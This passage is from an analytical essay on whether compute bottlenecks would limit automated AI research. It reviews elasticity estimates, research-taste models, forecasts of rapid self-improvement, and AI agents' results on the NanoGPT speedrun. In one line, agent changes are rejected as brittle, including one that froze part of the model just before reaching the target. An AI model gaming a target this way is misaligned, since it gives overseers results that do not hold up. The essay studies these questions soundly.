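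If hiring has been the main constraint, the budgets probably understate the value of labour. A company that cannot absorb new staff quickly would gain more from another researcher than that researcher's wage, and AI labour needs no recruiting and little onboarding. The headcounts also count all researchers equally, so they don't show what faster or more capable ones could do.

### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

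The raw-compute version leaves out the extra experiments that better algorithms allow on the same chips. Commenters raised this, and Whitfill and Wu accepted it, provided that the progress that makes models cheaper to run also makes experiments cheaper. In that case, the input to research is AK, experimental compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and its price has fallen much faster than the price of chips.

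To see what difference this made, they assumed that A had doubled every eight months, adjusted the relative price accordingly and estimated σ again, getting 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. What appears to be the same calculation is in an appendix to the paper and in the last row of the table above. The appendix describes the estimates as "qualitatively similar", although σ is now below 1, which implies complements rather than substitutes. With γ at 0.5, a σ of 0.89 would limit research speed to roughly 300 times today's, a limit too high to matter much in practice.

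However, the equation that Whitfill and Wu gave for this re-estimate seems to contain a slip. If AK replaces K in the production function, it has to replace K everywhere:

ln(AK/H) = constant + σ ln(wA/r)

Their equation has A on the right-hand side only, and the case of σ = 1 shows why this is a problem. In that case, a company divides its budget in fixed shares, so the number of chips per researcher depends on wages and chip prices but not on A. A should therefore cancel, as it does in the equation above, but it remains in theirs.

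The budget argument gives the same result without algebra. A company spends the same amount on chips whether one counts them in raw or efficiency-adjusted units. If compute took a growing share of the budget while getting cheaper, σ is above 1 in either unit. Accounting for A makes the fall in price steeper, which lowers the estimate from 2.58 towards 1, but can't lower it below 1 if the series are steady trends. Under that simplification, and with A still doubling every eight months, the corrected estimate would be about 1.5. This is a rough correction of a rough estimate, and it has all the problems of the one-third rule. But 0.89 should probably not count as evidence that labour and raw compute are complements.

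None of this changes the near-frontier version, because a better algorithm makes both the experiments and the final run more efficient, so A cancels out of their ratio. But it cancels only while companies keep enlarging their final runs. A company that stopped at a fixed level of capability could use every gain in efficiency to run more tests at that level, which Whitfill and Wu thought might be a way around the bottleneck.

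### An older estimate and the search for newer ones

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), which predates the chatbot boom, bases its estimate on the inputs and output of research teams rather than on company budgets. It covers 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021 for two standard tasks, classifying images and finding objects in them. Output was the improvement over the baseline models researchers were using at the time. The inputs were the compute used for each model and the "human capital" of its authors, which a neural network trained on about 49,000 papers inferred from their publication records.

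Across both tasks, a 1% increase in compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and a 1% increase in human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. When Besiroglu and colleagues let σ vary, their estimates of it clustered tightly around 1, and slightly above 1 for the task with more data.

This is the most direct of the estimates, but it concerns a different kind of research. Its compute figures come from published models, so they miss failed experiments. Many of the experiments were also small by today's standards, so the data would barely reflect a shortage of near-frontier tests. The human-capital measure has no natural unit, as the paper states, so nobody can say how many researchers a doubling represents. The method for estimating σ is an approximation that works best when σ is close to 1, so it can support a value near 1 better than it can measure one far from 1.

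Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a cost-minimising company should spend between 29 and 44 percent of its research budget on compute. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent 59 to 87 percent, according to the figures above. If σ were exactly 1 and the weights had stayed the same, the share should not have risen. It might have risen because labour and raw compute are substitutes and chips got cheaper, or because labour and large experiments are complements and those experiments got more expensive. The two regressions differ because of this same ambiguity. The share might also be higher because language models need more compute than image classifiers.

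By September 2026, Whitfill and Wu had co-written a paper with Cunningham and others that calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive and lists no other estimate of this elasticity. The group still considers it unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of training runs. In October, Tadepalli also cited the 2025 paper for the possibility that experimental compute strongly complements research labour.

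Newer spending data may be harder to use. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024 and more than half of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter. These totals include the cost of serving customers. Epoch also found that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use had recently been doubling about every month. So from 2025 onwards, headcount is no longer a fair measure of research labour, and cheaper chips lower the price of both labour and experiments. A regression on the relative price of people and chips can't separate those effects.

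Cunningham and colleagues would prefer companies to run experiments that randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, then compare the teams' progress. That would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest varying AI labour instead. Companies could also ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

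Such a survey would settle little unless managers answered very precisely. With γ at 0.5 and no parallelisation penalty, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research 1.33 times if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if σ is 1 and 1.46 times if σ is 2. The difference is clearer with a tenfold increase, which speeds up research 1.8 times if σ is 0.5 and 3.2 times if σ is 1. AI labour is probably the only kind that a company could increase that much for an experiment.

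## Are faster or more capable researchers different from more researchers?

Even a perfect estimate of σ from headcounts would only measure the value of adding researchers like the ones companies already employ. A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's paper saw this as a gap in their argument, writing that parallel labour and compute might be complements while greater speed or capability could still replace compute. The spending data would not show this, because AI companies can buy very little extra speed or capability.

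A company can double its staff, but it can't hire a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a human. It can hire better researchers, and companies pay the best ones very well, though some of that pay may be for a reputation that impresses investors. Few such people are available to hire, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their analysis ignores differences in researcher quality.

Growth models of AI research have mostly left out this difference too. They measure research labour as a single quantity, so a more capable researcher counts as several ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that this assumption implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, but it shows only that more researchers cannot always replace more capable ones. It doesn't show whether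 capability can replace compute, because Radford also needs chips to test his ideas, and Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute.

### Better experiments work like extra chips

A more capable researcher may do the same work in less time, which adds to L in the CES function. She may also choose and design experiments so that each one teaches her more. In that case the company's chips produce as much knowledge as a larger stock of chips would have produced before, and her skill multiplies K. If each unit of compute yields q times as much as today, the function becomes

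speed = [γ(qK)^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As L grows without limit, speed now approaches q × γ^(1/ρ). Extra labour cannot move this ceiling, but q multiplies it.

With ρ = −0.4 and γ = 0.5 again, 100 times today's labour makes research 3.9 times as fast as today. Another fivefold increase in labour, to 500 times today's, raises the speed only to 4.6 times today's. If labour instead stays at 100 times today's and each experiment yields five times as much (an invented figure), research becomes 14.6 times as fast as today, and the ceiling on its speed rises from 5.7 to 28 times today's.

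The difference is so large because labour is already plentiful in this example. One percent more labour would raise the speed of research by only 0.14 percent, while experiments one percent more informative would raise it by 0.86 percent. People who think labour and compute are strong complements therefore have the most reason to care about q. If σ were zero and labour plentiful, extra researchers would add nothing, but doubling the yield of each experiment would double the speed of research.

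Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments can already represent this kind of capability. Their factor x allows for tests smaller than the full training run, and a researcher who could learn the same thing from smaller tests would raise x. They treat x as fixed and note that its value then doesn't affect the conditions for an explosion. That is right as long as AI systems are no better than people at extrapolating from small tests. If they are better, a large speed-up would be possible even with a true σ of zero.

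Serial speed changes the formula less than capability does. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast supplies ten times the labour without the duplicated work and meetings that ten people would need, but this still only increases L. Speed raises q only if the extra thinking time between experiments leads to better experiments, and one commenter on this question suspected that the gains from thinking longer fall off quickly.

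Davidson has defended counting capability as extra labour. He grants that perhaps no number of average people could match one super-genius, but a number can be estimated for somebody slightly above average. Perhaps one standard deviation of ability is worth three times as many researchers, and tripling the researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation also multiplies progress by 1.5, a model can keep tripling the number of imaginary researchers and still give the right speed, even when that number is absurdly large. On these figures, a genius who speeds up progress tenfold counts as about 500 average researchers.

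This works if σ is 1, because there is then no ceiling on what labour can contribute, and a gain in either labour or compute can be re-expressed as a gain in the other. If labour and compute are complements, the conversion treats all the benefit of capability as an increase in L, and the ceiling cancels most of it. This rules out by assumption the possibility that the commenter raised.

### What could limit the gain

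q can rise much only if today's experiments differ greatly in value and a more capable researcher can tell which are good before running them. If nobody could predict which attention rules would work in a large model, a brilliant researcher would have to test as many as a mediocre one.

There is also a limit to how much a researcher can gain just by choosing experiments well. Suppose one in ten of a company's experiments teaches it something. A researcher with perfect foresight would run only the useful ones and learn ten times as much from the same chips. The limit would be higher if useful experiments were rarer. To exceed it, she would need ideas that aren't on the company's list.

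A rise in q from 1 to 5 speeds up research once, by at most a factor of five. If ideas keep getting harder to find, research would slow from this higher speed unless capability kept rising and kept improving the experiments.

Estimates of how far this could go are guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to their AI 2027 scenario, guess that AI systems at the limits of intelligence could gain a factor of at least 1,000 over the best humans by choosing experiments well. They argue that returns do not seem to diminish sharply among the best human researchers, and that nothing suggests humans are close to the limits of intelligence. Both may be true, but neither is a reason to expect a factor of 1,000 rather than, say, 20.

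### Asking researchers about the best researchers

Differences between human researchers offer some evidence about q. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go at their company if everybody there were as good as its best than if everybody were as good as its median. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times as fast, compared with the 4 times that Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected.

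They attribute a factor of 3.25 to better selection of experiments. That would leave a factor of about 1.9 for everything else, such as writing code with fewer bugs. So if the answers are right, most of the best researchers' advantage is the kind that multiplies compute.

However, a real company already has its best people, and they probably influence what it tries more than their colleagues do. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore assumed that moving from a real company to an all-best one would give half of the gain in multiplicative terms, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. The same adjustment to the factor for selection gives a q of about 1.8. In the illustration above, this would raise the speed from 3.9 to about 6.4 and the ceiling from 5.7 to about 10. That gain is useful but far smaller than the gain from a q of 5, which would need AI researchers who choose experiments much better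 than the best people do now.

The survey's eight respondents were friends of the people asking, not a representative sample, and none of them has ever seen either of the two companies. Researchers who believe in rare talent may also exaggerate how much of a company's progress comes from it.

*Takeoff Forecast* also estimates the effect of speed alone. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that their work would run at 60 percent of its present pace with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, because research at the leading companies probably needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of her working time, so she would make progress at 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times the normal pace.

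These figures fit the CES function surprisingly well. With ρ = −0.4 and γ = 0.29, the formula also gives 40 percent for a tenth of the compute and 22 percent for a thirtieth, and it implies a ceiling of about 22. The estimate for speed is therefore quite consistent with the σ of 0.7 that Epoch borrowed from manufacturing. It is hardly evidence for that σ, because a σ of 1 with γ = 0.4 would give similar figures of 40 and 26 percent. But people can expect large gains from automated research without believing that speed easily replaces compute.

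Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the sevenfold estimate to AI researchers as good as the best humans by multiplying it by 3 for having 30 times as many of them and by 2.5 for their ability. They then roughly halved the result, to 26, because copies of one AI system might share the same blind spots. As a check, they took the typical answer of about 5 from the Forethought interviews, doubled it to convert overall AI progress into software progress, and multiplied by the same 2.5 to get 24. The close agreement surprised them, but it is not evidence about the value of capability, because both calculations use the same 2.5 from the same eight people.

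These guesses also depend on how the question is asked. When Forethought's interviewees estimated the gain from each possible improvement separately, their estimates multiplied to about 14 rather than 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a third method, guessing each part of the speed-up themselves. This gave 417, which they set aside as too high.

Davidson had assumed that giving AI researchers ten times as much effective training compute would make them capable enough to speed up research fourfold, and he used the survey to check this. Combined with an estimate of how much training separates a weaker expert from a stronger one, the survey implied a factor of only about 2.2. He took this as a sign that he might have given capability too much weight. But the lower figure also implied that a company with more compute should run more copies of its present AI rather than train a better one, which seemed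 wrong to him.

### A model that separates coding from taste

Many people in the field call skill at choosing experiments "research taste". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by a group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, separates research taste from coding labour. Coding labour helps a company carry out experiments faster, while research taste makes it better at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

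The model combines coding labour and experimental compute in a CES function to get the rate at which a company can run experiments. Research taste then determines the value of each experiment. With fixed compute, automated coding can raise the number of experiments only up to a ceiling, while better taste multiplies the progress from however many experiments the company runs. Capability speeds up research slightly more in this model than in the formula with qK, because a better-chosen experiment saves coding work as well as chips. In the earlier illustration, a fivefold improvement in taste would make research 19.6 times as fast instead of 14.6 times, with a ceiling of 28 in both cases.

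The forecast has three stages. AI systems first learn to do all of a company's coding. They then improve at research taste until they match the best human researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers. After that, AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence. Further gains in coding matter less and less along the way, because the company does not have the compute to run more experiments.

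In the fastest simulated runs, better taste is enough to keep research accelerating without more compute or better coding. AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity", which happens if AI systems' taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In other runs, the acceleration fades and reaching superintelligence requires more chips. With Lifland's preferred settings, the model gives a 26 percent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43 percent chance of less than three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, partly because the model doesn't include the possibility that companies with abundant labour could move to kinds of research that need less compute.

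The results depend on how much better research taste can get. In the model, a researcher three standard deviations above the human median has ideas about 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and each further three standard deviations multiplies that value by 3.7. An AI system nine standard deviations above the median would therefore have ideas about 50 times as valuable. One critic said they had no idea whether that was true. Nobody has observed a researcher near that level, so the model's values for most of the range that matters for an intelligence explosion are extrapolated from differences among humans.

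The same critic pointed out that the model treats a company's research taste as the average of its researchers' taste, although the best people can set the direction for everyone else. One of the modellers agreed and said they had meant to change this but ran out of time. If a few excellent people already decide how a company uses most of its chips, an AI system that only matched them would improve the company's experiments less than the average suggests. The gain would have to come from AI systems with better taste than anyone at the company.

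### Companies with slow researchers

The critic who invented Bob also imagined a company with all of OpenAI's resources, but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than humans and the best of whom are only as good as OpenAI's median researcher. This company would surely be much slower than OpenAI, perhaps ten times slower. By symmetry, the critic argued, a company whose staff were ten times faster than OpenAI's and all as good as its best researcher should be perhaps ten times faster or more. It would be surprising if the gains from faster and better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

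Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* explores this question using three imaginary companies. Each has the same total compute, equivalent to ten million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year, but a different amount of time to use it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
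| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at a leading AI company | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a company whose AI researchers are as good as the best humans and work 50 times as fast. SlowCorp's workforce is roughly as much weaker than NormalCorp's as AutomatedCorp's is stronger. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a year. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should be at least about ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is twenty. People who think SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp would be barely faster need to explain the difference.

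The CES function offers one explanation. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for the inefficiency of large teams by making the cut in staff smaller than the increase, so that each changes labour by a factor of about three. Combined with the 50-fold change in speed, this lowers or raises labour by a factor of about 160, before counting any difference in ability. With ρ = −0.4 and γ = 0.5, SlowCorp would then be nearly 40 times slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp would be only about 4 times faster. If σ were 1, SlowCorp would be about 13 times slower and AutomatedCorp about 13 times faster. So the appeal to symmetry amounts to assuming that σ is close to 1, at least across this range.

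Greenblatt and Lifland consider a similar objection. A farm with a hundredth of the water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times the water would hardly help. They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, again because compute has grown enormously since AlexNet, though this reason is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. They also ask the reader to imagine slow aliens who argue that research would gain little from anyone faster than themselves. The aliens would be wrong, and without some evidence particular to our situation, we have no better reason than they do to think that the gains stop at our level.

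Davidson thinks there is such evidence, and that it is the same as in Bob's case, since human researchers ask for more chips and the aliens would not. He wrote that it may be a strange coincidence that the balance lies near our own level of ability, but that we can observe that it does. He still called the alien company probably the strongest argument against a ceiling caused by a shortage of large experiments, because he could not quite believe that more compute would be useless to the aliens. They could use it to run every test at full size, or to search through many designs automatically, as evolution did when it produced intelligent brains with hardly any thought going into the design.

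Davidson's reply is good on speed and numbers. The demand for chips shows that compute has a large weight today, which limits what more of the same labour can add. But it doesn't show how well companies choose the experiments they run on those chips. A company of median researchers and a company of geniuses might both badly want more compute, yet learn very different amounts from it. The reply is therefore weaker against the thought experiment's point about ability than against its point about speed. However, ability is only one of three things that differ between the companies, and Greenblatt and Lifland do not estimate how much it contributes.

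A commenter on *Slow corporations* raised a more basic objection. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and nobody today would know what to do with them. Much of its trouble would come from using methods suited to the present ratio of labour to compute. In a world that had always had too few researchers, training runs might finish in a day and routine tuning would have been automated long ago. The commenter argued that AutomatedCorp should be compared with a SlowCorp from that world. That SlowCorp would still be slower than a normal company, but the commenter found it impossible to guess by how much. If this is right, part of Greenblatt's factor of ten comes from the suddenness of the change, and AutomatedCorp would not see a corresponding gain from that part.

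### Where research taste comes from

The argument that capability can replace compute is weaker if capability depends on experiments. Researchers learn which ideas are promising largely by testing them. In the discussion of Davidson's note, one participant argued that an AI system could learn some research taste from papers and other records, but that this taste would become less useful as the field moved on. For example, knowing which ideas improved small image classifiers in 2014 is of limited help with a frontier language model. To stay good at choosing experiments, AI researchers would need a steady supply of recent results. Fixed compute limits that supply, so q in the formula would depend on K.

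Davidson answered that AI systems could make much better use of the same results. If it takes 1,000 experiments to advance the field by one step, a human expert might take part in 10 of them, whereas an AI system could learn from all 1,000 because its copies can pool what they have seen. The other participant agreed in principle but noted that people in the same company also learn from each other's experiments, though less completely.

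Pooling what all the copies learn could be a large advantage, with up to a hundred times more experience per step in Davidson's example, but a company can gain it only once. When every copy already learns from every experiment, taste can improve further only if the AI systems learn more from each result or the company runs more experiments. An explosion driven by taste alone would therefore need AI systems that keep getting better at learning from limited experience, and surveys of human researchers can't show whether they will.

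AI systems might get some of the practice from old experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training an AI system to predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or giving it only data from more than six months ago and asking it to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. Companies have large archives of past experiments, so much of this training would need no new experiments. Companies could also measure research taste directly by comparing the AI system's predictions with those of their best researchers on the same experiments.

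## How could better researchers get more from the same compute?

Researchers can get more out of a fixed stock of chips by choosing experiments well. In Forethought's report on automating AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson list several other ways, including combining each result with all earlier ones and moving to kinds of research that need few experiments. Companies could also make their code faster. Each of these methods saves only a limited amount of compute.

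### Fewer wasted runs

Researchers choose experiments by estimating how much the company would learn from each one. A test whose result everybody can predict has little value, even if the idea works. A test that could rule out a whole family of attention rules may use no more compute than one that compares two near-identical rules. Labour spent on these estimates saves all the compute that the rejected runs would have used. Better selection stops saving compute once all the remaining experiments are worth running.

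Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives some evidence on how well AI systems choose the next step in research. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and had Claude models suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the human's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 percent of the time. The models could probably have prevented some detours, but a company that always followed their suggestions would also have replaced good decisions with worse ones. Anthropic did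 not measure how much compute the better suggestions would have saved.

Bugs waste compute when a run finishes with a worthless result. AI systems can review every line of code before a run starts, which could save at most the share of compute that bugs waste now. That share isn't public. Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, but bugs in experiments may be harder to spot because wrong results can look plausible.

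In another case, an upgrade at Anthropic was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. That saved labour and time, and it also saved compute if the chips would otherwise have stood idle.

Stopping a run that is going badly saves the compute that the rest of it would have used. A person can't watch hundreds of runs day and night, but AI systems could compare each one with similar past runs and end it once the outcome is clear. Every run still has to last long enough to give useful evidence. Some changes look bad at first but improve results later, so a researcher who stops runs too early will throw away good ideas.

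AI systems could also search a company's archive for experiments that already answer a question, or would after a new analysis. This saves the compute needed to repeat them, but helps less with new questions.

### A fixed budget of 1,000 chip-days

Suppose a company has 1,000 chip-days of compute for testing ideas, where a chip-day is one chip running for a day. A full test takes 10 chip-days, and one idea in ten works. If the company finishes every test, it can test 100 ideas and find 10 that work.

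Now suppose that better researchers can recognise a failing run after 4 chip-days, and that they choose ideas of which three in ten work. The table shows the effect of each change. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Average cost of a test | Tests | Useful findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 chip-days | 100 | 10 |
| Early stopping | 4.6 chip-days | 217 | 22 |
| Better selection | 10 chip-days | 100 | 30 |
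| Both | 5.8 chip-days | 172 | 52 |

The company gets about five times as many findings from the same chips, so q is about 5 in the formula with qK. This takes far more labour, which replaces compute here. If one idea in ten works, somebody has to come up with at least 517 ideas to find 52 good ones, and then pick out the 172 worth testing.

Early stopping alone raises the number of findings 2.2-fold and better selection alone raises it threefold. Together they raise it 5.2-fold in the table, less than the 6.5-fold expected from multiplying the two gains. The gains overlap because both improvements reduce the same waste, the 900 chip-days that originally went to ideas that failed. Early stopping therefore can't raise the tenfold limit on gains from perfect selection, because a researcher with perfect foresight would have no failing runs to stop.

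Mistakes reduce the gain, but not by much. If early stopping also ends one in five of the good runs, the company gets 44 findings rather than 52. The example probably also overstates the benefit because it counts failed tests as worthless, though researchers learn from those too.

### Faster code on the same chips

A company could raise the limit in this example by reducing the compute each test uses. If better code halved the compute needed for a run, the company would get 103 findings instead of 52, and perfect selection would give 200. Much of this work involves kernels, small programs that carry out a basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Rewriting a kernel mostly takes labour, along with short runs to time each version.

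However, chips have a maximum speed. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel that runs at 50 percent efficiency can at most double in speed. The kernel also accounts for only part of a training run, so making it twice as fast speeds up the whole run by much less than a factor of two.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication kernel for training its Gemini models. In this system, described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automated evaluators score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The task was to find a good rule for cutting large matrices into blocks that the chip can process efficiently. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve received no details of the hardware and worked only from measured running times. Its rule beat the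 rules human experts had designed and made the kernel 23 percent faster on average.

Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent by making one kernel 23 percent faster. That speedup reduces the kernel's running time by about 19 percent, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5 percent of training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

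Both results replace compute, since Google can now do the same work with fewer chips. On a three-month training run, a 1 percent saving frees the whole cluster for nearly a day. But a company would need about 70 improvements of 1 percent each to halve its training time.

Anthropic has reported a much larger gain from a standard task it gives to each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

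This result is about speeding up code. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup. Anthropic also didn't say how much compute the models used while searching. The comparison between models is more informative than the size of the speedup, and it shows very fast progress at a kind of work that can save compute.

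How much compute better tuning would save depends on how badly tuned a company's code is. It would probably save little on final training runs, because engineers already have strong reasons to optimise them. It may save more on experiments, since few people would spend a week tuning code they plan to run once. If AI labour makes that tuning almost free, companies could run their experiments with code nearly as efficient as the code for their largest runs.

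### AI agents on a problem that people had already optimised

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. It is a useful test of what happens when the easy improvements are gone. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 36 contributors who had together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, a 31-fold speedup.

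In *Expenditure horizon*, METR (2026) then had AI agents start from the record of 85.56 seconds and try to improve on it. Each agent had access to 32 H100 chips for up to five days and could spend up to $10,000, including the cost of running its own model. Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 percent of the spending in most runs. When METR retested the final programs, the apparent progress by the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, but rejected others as too brittle, such as one that froze part of the model just before it reached the target.

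METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each 1 percent improvement. It ignored their compute costs because these were small. Two contributors with 25 records between them had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR closely examined six of their records, which improved the time by an average of 1.6 percent each. If those six were typical, the pair spent $150 to $200 on chips for each 1 percent improvement.

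Opus 4.8 matched the human rate of $2,500 for each 1 percent gain, up to a total spend of $3,300. If 70 to 90 percent of that $2,500 went on experiments, $1,750 to $2,250 of it paid for compute, whereas most of the human spending paid for people's thinking. The agent used roughly ten times as much compute for the same gain, so in this case compute was replacing good judgement rather than the other way round.

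Part of the reason was METR's set-up, which gave the agents continuous access to all 32 chips and little reason to save them. METR expects that a better set-up would cut the agents' costs considerably, but doubts that it would raise the largest speedup they could reach. The estimates of human effort are also very uncertain. The Decoder notes in *METR introduces a new metric* that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

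GPT-5.5 found one of its improvements by studying the timing logs of runs it had already done. It then rewrote the code that loads training data, which saved about 0.4 percent. The maintainer called this the "coolest" of the agents' ideas. Most of the roughly 650 versions that GPT-5.5 tried were small variations in settings, which the maintainer described as "mostly fiddling with knobs". To replace compute, an AI system would have to make more use of the information it already has and try fewer small variations.

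Anthropic published a more impressive result in April 2026, on a less heavily optimised problem. Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

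These agents clearly replaced human labour. It is unknown whether they also replaced compute, because Anthropic did not report how much the two researchers used. The agents' methods also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a company would still need larger experiments to find out what works at that scale. Anthropic says that carrying out an experiment "now costs almost nothing in human time", but that the compute still costs something.

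### Work that needs few experiments

Some research improves a model after its main training run. Researchers can write better prompts, fine-tune the model on a small set of examples, or build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, check its work or divide a task among several copies. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that, in particular domains, a single improvement of this kind often helped as much as using five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using about a hundred times. A company that finds such an improvement can sometimes avoid a far more expensive training run.

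These methods still need inference compute for testing, but usually much less than training a large model takes. Their main limitation is that a gain in one domain may not carry over to others. Scaffolding that helps a model find software bugs won't necessarily help it invent a better attention rule, so it may not speed up AI research in general. Software can also probably get only so much out of a model without improving the model itself.

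AI systems can also improve the data, by filtering training text, writing practice problems, and building environments in which other models learn by trial and error. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They expect that filtering the text for a model's initial training gives only a one-time gain, whereas companies may be able to keep producing new data for later training. Writing practice problems takes mostly AI labour, but researchers usually have to train a model on new data to find out whether it helps, and that takes compute.

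Eth and Davidson also speculate that AI researchers short of compute might abandon machine learning and design AI systems explicitly, with little or no training. There is no evidence yet that this would work. They acknowledge that even successful workarounds may be slower than research with enough chips.

### Does only one route have to work?

Davidson uses this variety to argue against compute bottlenecks. The CES function with complements treats research like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, but in Forethought's note on bottlenecks he suggests that progress may depend on the strongest link instead. Perhaps AI researchers can learn enough from small tests, design much better experiments, make a lot of progress with scaffolding, or use AI systems to produce ever better data. Each route has its own ρ, and companies would move to the one where abundant labour helps most,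 so the sceptics are right only if compute limits every route.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how such progress could nevertheless run out. In their model, overall efficiency A depends on two algorithms with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and AI helps to improve only the second. If a system needs both and their compute costs add up, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two algorithms start out using equal amounts of compute. If AI makes the second ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55 percent of its original level, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. At the start, a one percent gain in the second algorithm raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent, but after the tenfold improvement the same gain adds only 0.09 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which research accelerates while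 AI improves the easy part, then stalls unless AI also begins to improve the other part.

Davidson's argument works if the routes are real alternatives, while the growth-spurt argument works if they are parts of one process that all have to improve. Faster kernels are fairly clearly part of one process, because they cannot make up for a poor model design and soon reach the limits of the chip. Scaffolding is more of an alternative, since a company can use it to improve an existing model without training a new one. Its gains can also multiply with those from better training methods, in which case they don't shrink just because the training methods have stopped improving.

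But a route can sustain an explosion only if it also has a lot of room left for improvement. Davidson's definition of a software intelligence explosion requires about 17 doublings of efficiency. A kernel at 50 percent efficiency has one doubling left, even if it accounts for the whole run. A fivefold gain from scaffolding equals 2.3 doublings and a hundredfold gain equals 6.6, and both gains are limited to particular domains. Better selection and early stopping make research faster but add no doublings themselves.

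Several approaches with limited gains could together produce a large gain if AI systems moved to the next as each ran out. That makes Davidson's argument fairly persuasive for the early part of an explosion, when many improvements that need little compute would still be available. It is weaker for the later part, because the remaining work would tend to be the hardest to do without compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes little compute, such as making models run more efficiently, and least where checking takes a lot, such as developing new model architectures. Architecture research could then limit overall progress, unless researchers can learn from small models which architectures will work in large ones.

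## Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Researchers use scaling laws to predict how a method will do in a large model from its results in small ones. They train the method at several sizes and record each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Then they fit a curve such as

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

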